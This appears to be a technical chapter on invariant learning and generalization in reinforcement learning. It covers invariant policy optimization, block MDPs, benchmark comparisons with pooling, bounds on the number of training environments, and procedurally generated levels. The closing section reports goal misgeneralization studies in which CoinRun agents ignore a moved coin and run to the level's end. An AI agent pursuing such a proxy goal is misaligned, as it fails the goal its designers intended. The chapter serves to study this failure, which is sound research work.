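The pooled network relied mainly on colour. The IRM network's training accuracy was more than 16 points lower, but its test accuracy was within about six points of that of a network given no colour information. Colour correlated with the label in the same direction in both training environments, as in the bandit with γ = 1 and γ = 0.5, and two environments were enough here. However, the designers had made the colour cue simple and strong, and they knew which feature the network should ignore.

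### Invariant Policy Optimization

*Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) adapted the objective to reinforcement learning by replacing labels with actions and prediction error with return. The method, IPO, searches for a representation on which a single policy earns the highest possible return in every training environment.

IPO turns the constraint into a game, an idea that Sonar and colleagues take from work by Ahuja and colleagues on classifiers. Each training environment is a player with its own policy network, but the agent always acts on the average of all the networks. For a choice among discrete actions, this means averaging the scores that the networks give each action and converting the result to probabilities. For continuous actions such as torques, it means averaging the means and standard deviations. Training repeats these steps:

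1. Update the representation Φ to increase the total return over all environments. A simpler version, called Fixed-Φ, skips this step and passes the raw observation to the policies.
2. Run the averaged policy in the first environment.
3. Update only the first environment's network, so that the averaged policy earns more in that environment. The other networks stay fixed.
4. Recompute the average, then do the same for the second environment, and so on through the list.

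The updates use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes a policy in small steps. After training, the averaged policy acts alone and needs no environment label.

The game stops at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can increase the return in its own environment by changing its own network. If a player can turn the average into any policy by changing its network and still cannot improve the return, the averaged policy must already be the best for that player's environment. When this is true of all players, the averaged policy is the best in every training environment, as the constraint requires.

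In the bandit with unprocessed features, no policy is best in both environments, so the outcome depends on the limits on the players' weights. Suppose each player's policy gives X₂ a weight of 1 and X₁ a weight between −5 and 5, and each update moves the player directly to its best choice. With γ = 1 and γ = −1, the updates push the two weights on X₁ in opposite directions until they reach 5 and −5, so their average is zero. With γ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the weights stop at 5 and −4.2. Their average is 0.4, which is the best weight for the environment with the weaker cue and not much lower than the 0.46 from pooling. Sonar and colleagues used small gradient steps rather than exact best choices, so their networks may behave differently, but this arithmetic gives no reason to expect the game to remove a cue when the training environments are similar.

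### Linear control with distractors

The most convincing results from Sonar and colleagues come from a linear control problem in which the agent has to keep a 20-number state and its own actions small. It observes 20 readings that reveal the state completely, along with 1,000 distractor readings. The state is a common cause of both sets of readings, but it affects the distractors through a random matrix that differs between environments. Within one environment the distractors are as informative as the useful readings, but a rule based on them is wrong in the next environment.

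The table gives the average cost in new environments, where lower is better. A controller that sees the true state has a cost of 32.1.

| Number of training environments | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 97.7 | 90.0 | 82.6 | 78.6 | 68.8 |
| Pooling with a two-layer linear policy | 86.2 | 75.3 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 51.4 |
| IPO with Fixed-Φ | 78.8 | 64.8 | 57.7 | 52.3 | 43.2 |
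| IPO with a learned Φ | 71.3 | 62.7 | 57.8 | 53.9 | 45.3 |

IPO with two environments did about as well as pooling with five. At ten environments, the cost of pooling was still 36.7 higher than that of the controller that observes the state, while the cost of IPO with Fixed-Φ was 11.1 higher. The gaps between pooling and IPO with Fixed-Φ range from 18.9 to 26.3, well above the standard deviations over ten runs, which are at most 9.2 for pooling and 3.5 for IPO with Fixed-Φ. Learning the representation helped with two environments but made little difference with more.

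The two-layer policy in the second row can represent the same controllers as ordinary pooling, but it does better because gradient descent on two layers tends to find controllers that depend less on the distractors. With five environments and only 100 distractors, its cost was 36.3, lower than IPO's 42.5 with Fixed-Φ and 38.5 with the learned representation. With 2,000 distractors, IPO with Fixed-Φ did much better, with a cost of 59.4 compared with 79.1 for the two-layer policy. The game's advantage over a good form of pooling therefore appears when distractors greatly outnumber useful features.

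### Grey keys and stiff doors

In the second experiment, an agent in a small grid world had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It trained on 48 levels, half with red keys and half with green ones. Pooling and IPO both earned an average reward of 0.94 on new levels with those colours. With grey keys, which were absent from training, pooling earned 0.80 ± 0.12 and IPO earned 0.85 ± 0.03. The ± values are standard deviations over ten training runs.

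The averages differ by 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.04, which is within the noise. The difference in spread is easier to distinguish from chance, so IPO may have avoided some bad runs without improving the typical one. Averaging could explain this without invariance, because the IPO agent combined two networks, each the size of the pooled agent's single network. It would be fairer to compare IPO with the average of two networks that were both trained on the pooled data. This concern does not apply to the linear problem, because the average of several linear controllers is also a linear controller.

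The third experiment used DoorGym, a simulator in which a robot opens doors with a hook. Sonar and colleagues trained on hinges with frictions of 0 and 0.1, then tested on much stiffer ones.

| Hinge friction in the test | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with pooling | 96.6% ± 2.1 | 94.0% ± 3.6 | 89.8% ± 8.1 | 83.4% ± 12.0 | 78.2% ± 13.7 |
| Success with IPO | 99.0% ± 1.3 | 96.0% ± 2.7 | 93.8% ± 5.9 | 87.4% ± 9.8 | 81.0% ± 12.6 |

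IPO's lead of 2.8 points at a friction of 1.5 means little with five runs per method and standard deviations of about 13. IPO led at every level of friction, but these results are not independent because they all test the same five pairs of policies. The way the robots opened the doors is more informative. All five IPO policies pulled with the inside of the hook, which works on stiff hinges. Only one of the pooled policies did so consistently, while three used the outside of the hook and one mixed the two techniques. This suggests a real difference between the methods, though the number of runs is small.

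Neither experiment tests confounding in the strict sense. Key colour was unrelated to reward in training, so grey keys mainly test how the network handles an unfamiliar input. The simulator codes red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5, which makes grey an extreme value. Hinge friction changes the physics rather than acting as a cue. Of the three experiments, only the linear problem contains a feature that is informative in training and misleading later.

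### Block MDPs

IPO learns which actions to take without modeling how the world works. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, proposed learning the stable part of the world first. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In a *block MDP*, the agent sees only an observation produced from the state, such as an image.

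Their environments share the same hidden states, dynamics and reward, and differ only in how a state produces an observation. A robot that washes dishes, for example, faces the same task whatever wallpaper the kitchen has. Zhang and colleagues also assume that each observation belongs to only one hidden state, so the agent can in principle work out everything relevant from what it sees. The hospital example would violate this assumption, because the files left out how the patient looked. The method addresses cues that accompany the true state, but not relevant variables that the agent cannot observe.

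The agent needs a *state abstraction*, a function that keeps the relevant part of an observation and discards the rest. Zhang and colleagues prove that the relevant part consists of all the reward's *causal ancestors*: its direct causes, their causes at the previous time step, and so on. An abstraction that keeps exactly these variables preserves both the reward and the dynamics in every environment of the family. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the direct causes are the cart's position and the pole's angle, which are enough to predict the current reward. To predict the return, the agent also needs both velocities, because they determine the next position and angle.

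If the observation is already a list of variables, their algorithm finds the ancestors by repeating invariant causal prediction:

1. Use records from all environments, with their labels, to find the variables that cause the reward.
2. For each variable found, search for the variables at the previous time step that cause it.
3. Continue until a round finds no new variables.

Each search uses a stricter significance level than a single test would, because errors could accumulate. This version assumes linear relations. Like other exhaustive subset searches, it is impractical with many variables.

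When observations are images, a neural network replaces the search. One encoder extracts the features that all environments share, and another extracts those specific to each environment. Two models predict how these two sets of features will change after an action, and a decoder combines the predictions into the next observation. Another model predicts the reward from the shared features alone. A classifier learns to predict the environment from the shared features, while the encoder that produces them learns to make the classifier's predictions as uncertain as possible. This trains the encoder to exclude features that identify the environment, such as wallpaper, from the shared set.

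This last step makes the shared features follow the same distribution in every environment, whereas IRM requires only that they have the same relation to the target. Arjovsky and colleagues had warned that matching distributions can discard a true cause that is more common in one environment than in another. This danger is smaller in block MDPs because the hidden dynamics are identical across environments, but it could still arise if the agent behaved differently in each environment and so visited different states.

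### What the block MDP experiments found

Zhang and colleagues began with three variables, where the third depended on the second but affected nothing. After training on three environments, the linear algorithm kept the first two variables. A model that used only those two had no additional error when the experimenters set the third to new values, while a model that used all three had an error that grew without limit as those values became more extreme.

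They then trained the neural version on images of Cheetah Run, a simulated running robot, in two environments with different background colours. It predicted what would happen against new backgrounds better than a model trained on pooled data. IRM started with a much larger error that fell very slowly, and Zhang and colleagues found it hard to tune. In a second test, networks learned to imitate an expert from two camera angles. When tested from a third angle, the invariant network's error rose during training, but more slowly than the alternatives' errors did. Both tests measured prediction error rather than reward.

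Only the last experiment trained a policy by reinforcement learning, on a task in which a cart has to swing a pole upright. The observation included a false reading, which was one of the true measurements multiplied by a factor that depended on the environment. The factor was 1 or 2 in the training environments and 3 in the test environment. The experiment also added noise to the true measurements but not to the false reading, to encourage the policy to rely on the false one. The invariant method lost much less reward in the test environment than either Soft Actor-Critic trained on pooled data or Soft Actor-Critic with an IRM penalty. Soft Actor-Critic trained on pooled data failed even without the added noise.

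The reinforcement learning experiment tests the mechanism directly, because the hidden factor changes how the cue relates to the state. But it is small, with one task, one planted cue and a short list of measurements as input. The image experiments and the reinforcement learning experiment each cover half of the problem, and neither shows an agent learning an invariant policy from images.

### Extensions

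A related method, described in *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Tomar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), uses a single task and treats each policy that the agent follows during training as an environment. Different policies visit different states, so a correlation created by one policy may disappear under another. The method tries to predict each state variable's next value using only that variable's causes. The paper reports more accurate models of tasks such as a simulated humanoid, and faster learning on several control tasks. The method could help with the cues that Suau and colleagues describe, but not with the daylight cue in the driving example, because changing the policy doesn't affect daylight.

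*Invariant Causal Representation Learning for Generalization in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Hernández Lobato and Schoelkopf, ICLR workshop, 2022) proposes a framework that uses a diverse set of environments to learn a representation without spurious features, then builds policies and dynamics models on top of it. The paper gives theoretical guarantees for new environments, under assumptions about how environments can change, and reports better results than several baselines on synthetic and real-world data.

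Other work tried to fix IRM itself. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) first recovers the hidden variables behind the data, up to simple transformations, and then looks for an invariant predictor. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) cites follow-up studies showing that IRM is poorly suited to finding predictors that work in new environments when the relations are nonlinear, as they are in nearly all uses of neural networks.

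### The comparison with well-tuned pooling

The main empirical objection comes from image classification. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had also co-written the IRM paper, suspected that new methods had looked good because researchers compared them with weak versions of pooling. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, they built DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets, and trained 45,900 networks to compare pooling with eight specialized methods, including IRM. Every method used the same network architectures and data augmentation, and each got 20 random hyperparameter settings to try.

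The result depended partly on how the experimenters chose the final settings, such as λ. They tried three methods, and the table gives the accuracy in unseen environments for each.

| Data used to select the settings | Pooling, seven datasets | IRM, seven datasets | Pooling, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh images from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
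| Each training environment held out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No specialized method beat pooling by more than one percentage point on average, however the experimenters chose the settings. Pooling also beat the best previously published results on four of the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning.

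One reply is that most of these datasets do not pose the problem that IRM is meant to solve. In six of the seven, the environment changes the style of the images, for instance from photographs to cartoons, but probably not which label goes with which image. The environment changes the relation between image and label only in Colored MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues had predicted that pooling would do well when people assign labels by looking at the image, because that process is much the same everywhere. This prediction does not cover rewards that depend on something the agent cannot see.

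But IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST appeared only when the experimenters used images from the test environment to choose settings, and nobody has those images before deployment. In the training environments, colour matches the label 80% and 90% of the time and predicts it better than shape does, so validating on images from those environments favours a small λ and a network that uses colour. Testing an agent on fresh levels fails to detect a false cue for the same reason. Holding out a training environment for validation should help in principle, but Colored MNIST has only three environments. With one used for testing and another for validation, IRM trains on a single environment and has no other to compare it with.

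Later results support this. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) compares its own method with pooling, IRM and twelve others on three environments labelled +90%, +80% and −90%, apparently those of Colored MNIST. In the −90% environment, where the correlation reverses, pooling scored 21.1%, IRM scored 21.5%, and none of the other twelve exceeded 27.6%. The new method scored 59.9%. If the labels do refer to Colored MNIST, IRM scored far below the 66.9% in the original experiment, probably because of how the settings were selected. The new method's result suggests that progress on the task is possible, though a paper's results for its own method call for more caution than its results for others.

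The objection also applies to reinforcement learning, where the published comparisons have the weakness that DomainBed was meant to correct. In the key and door experiments, Sonar and colleagues ran pooling with each simulator's default settings and used the same settings for IPO, but with half the learning rate. They do not report how pooling performs at the lower rate. IPO also used half the learning rate in linear control, but its gains there are probably too large for this to explain. In the key and door experiments, the lower learning rate and the averaging of two networks might account for the whole difference.

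## How many environments are needed and how they must differ

The methods described so far assume that a relation which holds in every training environment will also hold elsewhere. Saengkyongam and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. They assume that if the distribution of the reward given some set of features is the same in all observed environments, it is the same in every environment the agent could meet. Because this assumption concerns unseen environments, no test on the training data can confirm it. The data can only rule out unstable relations, and only if they include an environment in which those relations change.

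### Identical environments

Suppose γ = 1 in both training environments of the one-step bandit, where the cue is X₁ = γU + noise. The best weight on X₁ is then 0.5 in both, the residuals have the same distribution, and {X₁, X₂} passes every invariance test, as does the correct set {X₂}. The algorithm picks the passing set with the higher estimated reward, which is the one that includes the cue. It would make the same choice with a hundred environments if γ were 1 in all of them.

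Researchers can easily create identical environments by accident. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that splitting one large data set at random produces two halves with the same distribution. Splitting by the value of some variable makes the groups differ, but it can destroy the relation that the learner is looking for. If someone split the bandit's records into positive and negative rewards, the relation between X₂ and the reward would differ between the two groups, and the test would reject {X₂}. A useful environment label, such as which hospital a record came from, records something that changes how the cue arises without changing the reward's mechanism.

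### Different environments with the same best prediction

Environments can also differ in the confounder's effect without exposing the cue. In the bandit, the expected value of U given X₁ is X₁ · γ/(γ² + 1). The slope is the same for any γ and its reciprocal, such as 0.4 for both γ = 2 and γ = 0.5, because a larger γ strengthens the signal in X₁ but also stretches its scale.

In both of these training environments, the best prediction of the reward for action 0 is X₂ + 0.4X₁. Fitting each environment separately exposed the cue at γ = 1 and γ = 0.5, but here it gives identical weights. Even the exact form of invariant risk minimization (IRM) keeps the cue, because this prediction satisfies the constraint and has an average squared error of 1.5, compared with 2.0 for X₂ alone. The resulting policy earns 1.07 and 0.87 per round in the two training environments, but only 0.42 at γ = −1 and −0.10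 at γ = −3. A policy that ignores the cue earns 0.80 in all four environments.

A method that compares whole distributions can still detect the difference. The variance of U that remains once X₁ is known is 1/(γ² + 1), which is 0.2 at γ = 2 and 0.8 at γ = 0.5. The reward's own noise adds 1 to each, so the residuals have variances of 1.2 and 1.8. About 190 action-0 records from each environment would be enough to detect this difference in variance with 80% probability at the 5% significance level. No two values of γ give both the same slope and the same variance, so in this bandit any two different environments are enough for such a method, given enough data.

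A third environment with a third value of γ would resolve the ambiguity for IRM. For any predictor that uses the cue, the IRM penalty is zero only when γ solves a quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions. The penalty therefore cannot be zero in all three environments, so IRM excludes the cue.

### One equation per environment

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked how the number of environments needed grows with the number of false cues. They studied classification with a label y that is either +1 or −1. Given the label, the invariant features have the same normal distribution in every environment, with a mean proportional to y. The other d features, the false cues, also have means proportional to y, but those means and the features' common variance depend on the environment. The learner observes a fixed mixture of all the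 features and has unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the choice of environments or the objective.

A small example shows what goes wrong with too few environments. Suppose a network has to distinguish cows (+1) from camels (−1) in photographs from two countries, and the background's greenness and brightness both correlate with the animal. All features have a variance of 1. For cows, greenness averages 2 in country A and 1 in country B, while brightness averages 1 in A and 2 in B. For camels, these averages have the opposite signs.

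In this model, the best weight on a feature is twice its mean for cows divided by its variance. For greenness alone, this is 4 in country A and 2 in country B, which shows that the feature is unstable. But the sum of greenness and brightness has a mean of 3 and a variance of 2 in both countries, so its best weight is always 3. A representation that keeps the sum satisfies IRM's constraint even though it contains only background features.

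If the animal's shape is an invariant feature with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, a classifier that uses only shape is right 84% of the time. In both countries, a classifier that uses only the sum is right 98% of the time, and one that uses both shape and the sum is right 99% of the time. IRM therefore selects a classifier that relies on the background. In a country where both background correlations reverse, the classifier that uses both shape and the sum would be right only 7% of the time.

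The general argument counts equations. A combination of false features with weights p₁, …, p_d, scaled so that their squares sum to 1, satisfies the constraint if its mean divided by its variance has the same value t in every environment. In environment e this requires

p₁μ₁ᵉ + … + p_dμ_dᵉ = t · σₑ²,

where μᵢᵉ is the mean of false feature i for y = +1 and σₑ² is the variance. Each environment contributes one linear equation, and there are d + 1 unknowns: the d weights and t. As long as there are fewer equations than unknowns, a solution other than zero exists. Each new environment normally reduces the number of independent combinations that survive by one. With ten false features, two environments leave nine combinations, ten environments leave one and eleven leave none.

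Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this count is exact for linear problems. If there are at most d environments and their means are linearly independent, the best solution to the IRM objective uses false features. With more than d environments, the best solution is the optimal invariant predictor, except in degenerate cases. A third country with an average greenness of 3 and brightness of 0 would be a degenerate case, because the sum would again have a mean of 3. Exact coincidences are unlikely, but near coincidences matter when data are limited, because a mean of 3.1 is hard to distinguish from 3.

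They also prove that a classifier that uses only false features can, like the sum here, beat the optimal invariant predictor in every training environment where those features are informative enough. In their numerical examples, this remained possible until the number of environments was close to the number of false features minus the number of invariant ones.

Arjovsky and colleagues had already given d − r + d/r as a sufficient number of environments for linear IRM. Here d is the total number of inputs, and r is the number of independent features the representation keeps. For the bandit, which has two inputs and one combined feature, the formula gives three, in agreement with the quadratic equation. For 1,000 inputs and ten retained features, it gives 1,090. The bound of Rosenfeld and colleagues depends instead on the number of false features, which can be far smaller than the number of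 pixels in an image.

### Why fewer environments may be enough

Arjovsky and colleagues describe their bound as pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in their experiments. This is consistent with the count for the coloured digits, because colour is a single false feature. In another experiment, on synthetic data with ten causal and ten non-causal variables, they trained on three environments, although their bound would require twelve. In all eight versions of the task, IRM estimated the causal weights with a smaller average error than pooling or invariant causal prediction, but a smaller error does not require removing the false features completely.

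The count also assumes that the learner uses only the information in IRM's constraint. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, use the same linear model but look for the false features directly:

1. Average the inputs of one class in each environment.
2. Find the directions in which these averages differ. Only false features can cause such differences, because the invariant features have the same average everywhere.
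3. Remove those directions from the data and train an ordinary classifier on what remains.

The averages from E environments differ in at most E − 1 directions, so this procedure also needs d + 1 environments to find d false features. With k classes, each class can reveal E − 1 directions of its own, so the number of environments needed falls to d/k + 1, rounded up. For example, finding ten false features with five classes would take three environments. The number doesn't fall in the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues because the averages of its two classes are mirror images, so the second class adds no new directions.

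A variant that compares variances instead of averages needs only two environments, however many false features there are. The variance of the false features must differ between the two environments, while that of the invariant features must stay the same. Comparing variances helps here for the same reason as in the bandit with γ = 2 and γ = 0.5, where the spread of the data showed a difference that the best prediction did not.

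Wang and colleagues tested both variants on synthetic tasks with five invariant and five false features, using 10,000 samples per environment. On the tasks closest to the theory, the variant based on averages matched an ideal invariant predictor with more than five environments, while IRM needed more. On tasks where the variances differed between environments, the second variant matched the ideal predictor with only two environments.

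They also applied the methods to the features of networks already trained to classify photographs. In a data set of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds, an ordinarily trained network was 62.9% accurate on the worst combination of bird and background. This rose to 76.1% with averages and 82.5% with variances. The two backgrounds served as the environments, so the experimenters had labelled the false cue in advance. A network trained to minimize its error on the worst combination already reached 90.8%, and the new methods changed this by less than half a percentage point.

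### When more environments do not help

The practical version of IRM can fail no matter how many environments it is trained on. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduce the coloured-digits task to two inputs, shape and colour, each equal to +1 or −1. In their example, shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. Colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. The table gives half the average squared error of each predictor.

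| Predictor | Colour matches 80% | Colour matches 75% | Colour matches 10% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

To see why, let the predictor be a · shape + b · colour, and let c be the correlation between colour and label. The practical penalty is zero if

(a² + b² − 0.8a) + bc(1.6a − 1) = 0.

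Setting a = 0.625 makes the second part zero for every value of c, and b = 0.33 then makes the first part zero. This predictor uses colour, yet its penalty is zero in every environment of this kind. The exact constraint would exclude it, because that constraint tests whether any change to the predictor's output would help, while the practical penalty tests only rescaling.

Kamath and colleagues prove that the failure can persist with infinitely many training environments. The penalty is the same for both predictors, so training selects the one with the lower training error. This is the predictor that uses colour as long as colour matches the label in more than about 71% of the training data. An environment where the correlation reverses would therefore help, because it would raise that predictor's training error. The failure also requires shape to match the label at least about 85% of the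 time, because below that no value of b makes the first part zero. This is why the practical method succeeds in the original task, where shape matches the label 75% of the time.

In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, Huh and Baidya (2022) replace IRM's condition with the requirement that the average product of prediction and label be the same in every environment. In the two-input example this product is 0.8a + bc, so two different values of c are enough to force b to zero. For linear problems in general, they prove that more than d environments remove d false features, without assuming two classes or normal noise. The condition requires the relation between the true features and the label to contribute the same average product in every environment. If X₂ had a different mean in each environment of the bandit, as in the original version by Saengkyongam and colleagues, the correct predictor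 could violate the condition.

Nonlinear representations raise a more serious problem. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that returns only the invariant features for inputs close to the training data and all features elsewhere. With 100 false features, it can differ from the invariant representation on fewer than four training inputs in a million, so its penalty is almost zero. In an environment far enough from all the training environments, it behaves like the pooled predictor on nearly every input, and its error rate can exceed 97% if the false correlations reverse strongly. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such a representation exists and that the objective barely penalizes it, but not that training would find it. Ruling it out would require training environments that roughly cover the range of possible environments, in which case they would expect pooling to do just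 as well.

Environments can also be too different. The exact IRM constraint compares predictions only for representations that occur in more than one environment. If every photograph from country A showed dawn light and every photograph from country B showed midday light, a network could recognize the country from the light and apply that country's best rule. Each rule would be optimal where it applied, so the constraint would hold even though the network used the background in both countries. Ahuja and others, cited by Kamath and colleagues, argue that IRM can beat pooling only if the inputs from different environments overlap substantially. Environments should therefore differ in the confounder's effect but cover largely the same range of inputs.

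### Environments drawn at random

All these bounds concern performance in every possible environment. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, require only that a classifier do acceptably well in nearly all new environments drawn from the same distribution as the training ones. Their only assumption about how the environments are related is that some classifier in the chosen class has a fairly low error in all of them.

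Their learner minimizes its worst error over the training environments. The number of environments it needs depends on what they call the *domain shattering dimension*. This is the size of the largest set of environments for which some classifier in the class can do well on any chosen subset and badly on the rest. They prove that this dimension is at most proportional to d · log(1/α), where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is, and α is the gap between the error the learner is allowed and the error achievable in every environment. If all the environments are similar enough, the dimension is 1.

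A learner can meet this guarantee without identifying any false cue. The pooled policy from the bandit, for example, would meet it if γ always fell between 0.5 and 1. Random sampling can also miss rare environments, even when they are within the distribution. If busy evenings made up 1% of the environments in the driving example, there would be a 37% chance that a hundred random draws included none.

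*Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) works towards guarantees that require the number of environments to grow only logarithmically. Like the work of Rosenfeld and colleagues, it studies prediction with unlimited data from each environment.

### What carries over to policies

The numerical bounds above apply to supervised prediction, where the learner's output does not affect the data. Saengkyongam and colleagues study one-step decisions and assume that the environments differ enough.

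The counting argument applies fairly directly to one-step decisions, because predicting the reward of one action is an ordinary regression problem if the learner corrects for how the earlier policy chose its actions. Records of several actions might reduce the number of environments needed, as multiple classes do in classification, but only if the actions' rewards provide different information. In the bandit, the reward for action 1 is the mirror image of the reward for action 0, so the second action adds no new equation.

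A policy can also succeed when the prediction it relies on still depends on a spurious cue. In the example of Kamath and colleagues, all three trained predictors give outputs with the same sign for every input and differ only in confidence. An agent rewarded for naming the right class would make the same choices with any of them, and would be right 90% of the time even after the colours reversed. A bound on the number of environments needed to remove a cue from the prediction can therefore overstate the number needed for a good policy.

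This framework is harder to apply to decisions over many steps. The equations treat the averages and variances of the features as fixed in each environment, but an agent moving through a maze visits different states when its policy changes, so those averages and variances can change too. Where a cue depends on the agent's behaviour, several policies in one environment might provide several equations. The method of Tomar and colleagues similarly treats each policy as an environment.

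The linear control experiment by Sonar and colleagues suggests that the count may be a poor guide to reward when there are too few environments. The experiment had 1,000 distractor readings and at most ten training environments, so by a count of the distractors, most false combinations should have survived. Yet the control cost of their method with Fixed-Φ fell with every increase in environments. The experiment does not follow the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, but it shows that an agent can recover much of the lost performance long before it has enough environments to exclude every false cue.

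## Training on many generated levels

The methods described so far compare environments, so they need a record of which environment each piece of data came from. Many reinforcement learning researchers keep no such record. They train the agent in a simulator that changes from one episode to the next and rely on the variety to make the policy robust.

The variety usually comes from one of two techniques. *Domain randomization* draws the simulator's settings, such as colours, masses and friction, at random from a fixed distribution. Roboticists use it to train policies in simulation before running them on physical robots. *Procedural generation* builds whole levels with an algorithm that turns a random number, called a seed, into a layout of walls, enemies and starting positions. The two overlap, because a level generator fed with random seeds also samples settings from a fixed distribution.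 With either technique, the training algorithm samples a batch of levels, runs the agent in them, updates the policy on the combined experience and repeats. This is a form of pooling that uses thousands or millions of levels instead of a few labelled environments.

### How randomization breaks a correlation

A correlation between two variables disappears if the generator draws them independently. If the driving simulator of Ding and colleagues had chosen the number of vehicles at random, independently of the time of day, some evenings would have been busy and brightness would have carried no information about traffic. Randomizing the number of vehicles in this way is a causal intervention on traffic. A policy that slowed down for daylight would then get less reward than one that slowed down for vehicles, so ordinary training would favour the right policy without any labels.

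Randomization can also reduce a policy's reliance on a cue without eliminating it. In the one-step bandit, the pooled policy's weight on the cue X₁ is 0.5 when γ is 1 in every level. When γ varies across levels with mean 1 and variance 4, the weight falls to 0.17. This change raises the reward at γ = −1 from 0.33 to 0.65 and lowers the reward at γ = 1 only from 0.98 to 0.91.

But a generator varies two features independently only if its designers chose to sample them separately. If one rule sets both features, they stay correlated across all the levels, and a simulator that leaves out a confounder cannot vary it at all.

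### More levels, better scores on new levels

The standard evidence that variety helps comes from video games. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin gives a reward. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply, and tested them on new levels from the same generator. Each agent trained for 256 million time steps, however many levels it had. The table shows averages over five runs for two network architectures. The scores appear to be percentages of levels solved.

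| Training levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels | Smaller network, training | Smaller network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 99.5 | 66.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 97.9 | 70.5 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 95.7 | 72.5 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 90.2 | 78.4 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 89.2 | 87.6 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 90.9 | 90.0 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks did almost perfectly on those levels but scored only about 67 on new ones, which suggests that they had partly memorized the training levels. The deeper network needed several thousand levels to close most of the gap. Other games required more levels. In randomly generated mazes where the agent could see only nearby squares, the score on new levels was 68.1 after training on 1,000 mazes, 93.1 after 32,000 and 99.1 after 128,000.

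*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the measurement to Procgen, a collection of 16 generated games that includes CoinRun. Agents overfitted to small training sets in almost every game, and some needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), reports that agents need 500 to 1,000 training levels before they generalize to new ones at all.

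In many of the games, once the training set passed a certain size, enlarging it further also raised the score on the training levels. The researchers attribute this to a natural curriculum, in which the agent learns skills on easy levels that help it with hard ones.

In another experiment, the agent played the same sequence of levels in every episode, moving on to the next level whenever it completed one. It became competent at the first several levels in most games, but when Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the sequence, they found that the agent had learned almost nothing that applied to other levels.

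These experiments show that variety makes agents more competent on new levels. They do not show which goal the agents learned.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun has the same flaw as the mazes where the cheese is always in one corner. The confounder is the generator's placement rule, which put the coin at the far right of every training and test level. A score of 98.3 on new levels could therefore come from a policy that seeks the coin or from one that runs to the right.

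Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished between the two policies. They trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always next to the wall at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

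How often such an agent collects the coin is weak evidence of its goal, because the coin may lie on its route. In a replication described in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* suggests that the difference of 3.63 percentage points may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

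The CoinRun failure is another case of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues define this as a failure in which the agent earns low reward, but its path is better explained by an agent heading for some target than by a policy reacting to its surroundings without one.

They checked the definition on simulated paths in a small grid. Under it, the probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent was 0.9999 for paths leading efficiently to the wrong square and 0.07 for paths on which the agent got lost. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger tasks, so in the games they relied on watching the agents.

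The definition explains why a large number of levels can be misleading. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent must train on fairly diverse levels before it can misgeneralize in this way, because otherwise it would memorize action sequences and fail incompetently. There must also be a *proxy goal*, such as reaching the end of the level, that correlates with the true goal in training but not later. Adding more levels of the same kind provides the diversity but leaves the two goals correlated in training.

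### What the CoinRun agent had learned

The agent might have been running to the right, or it might have been heading for the end wall, which the coin had always been next to. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

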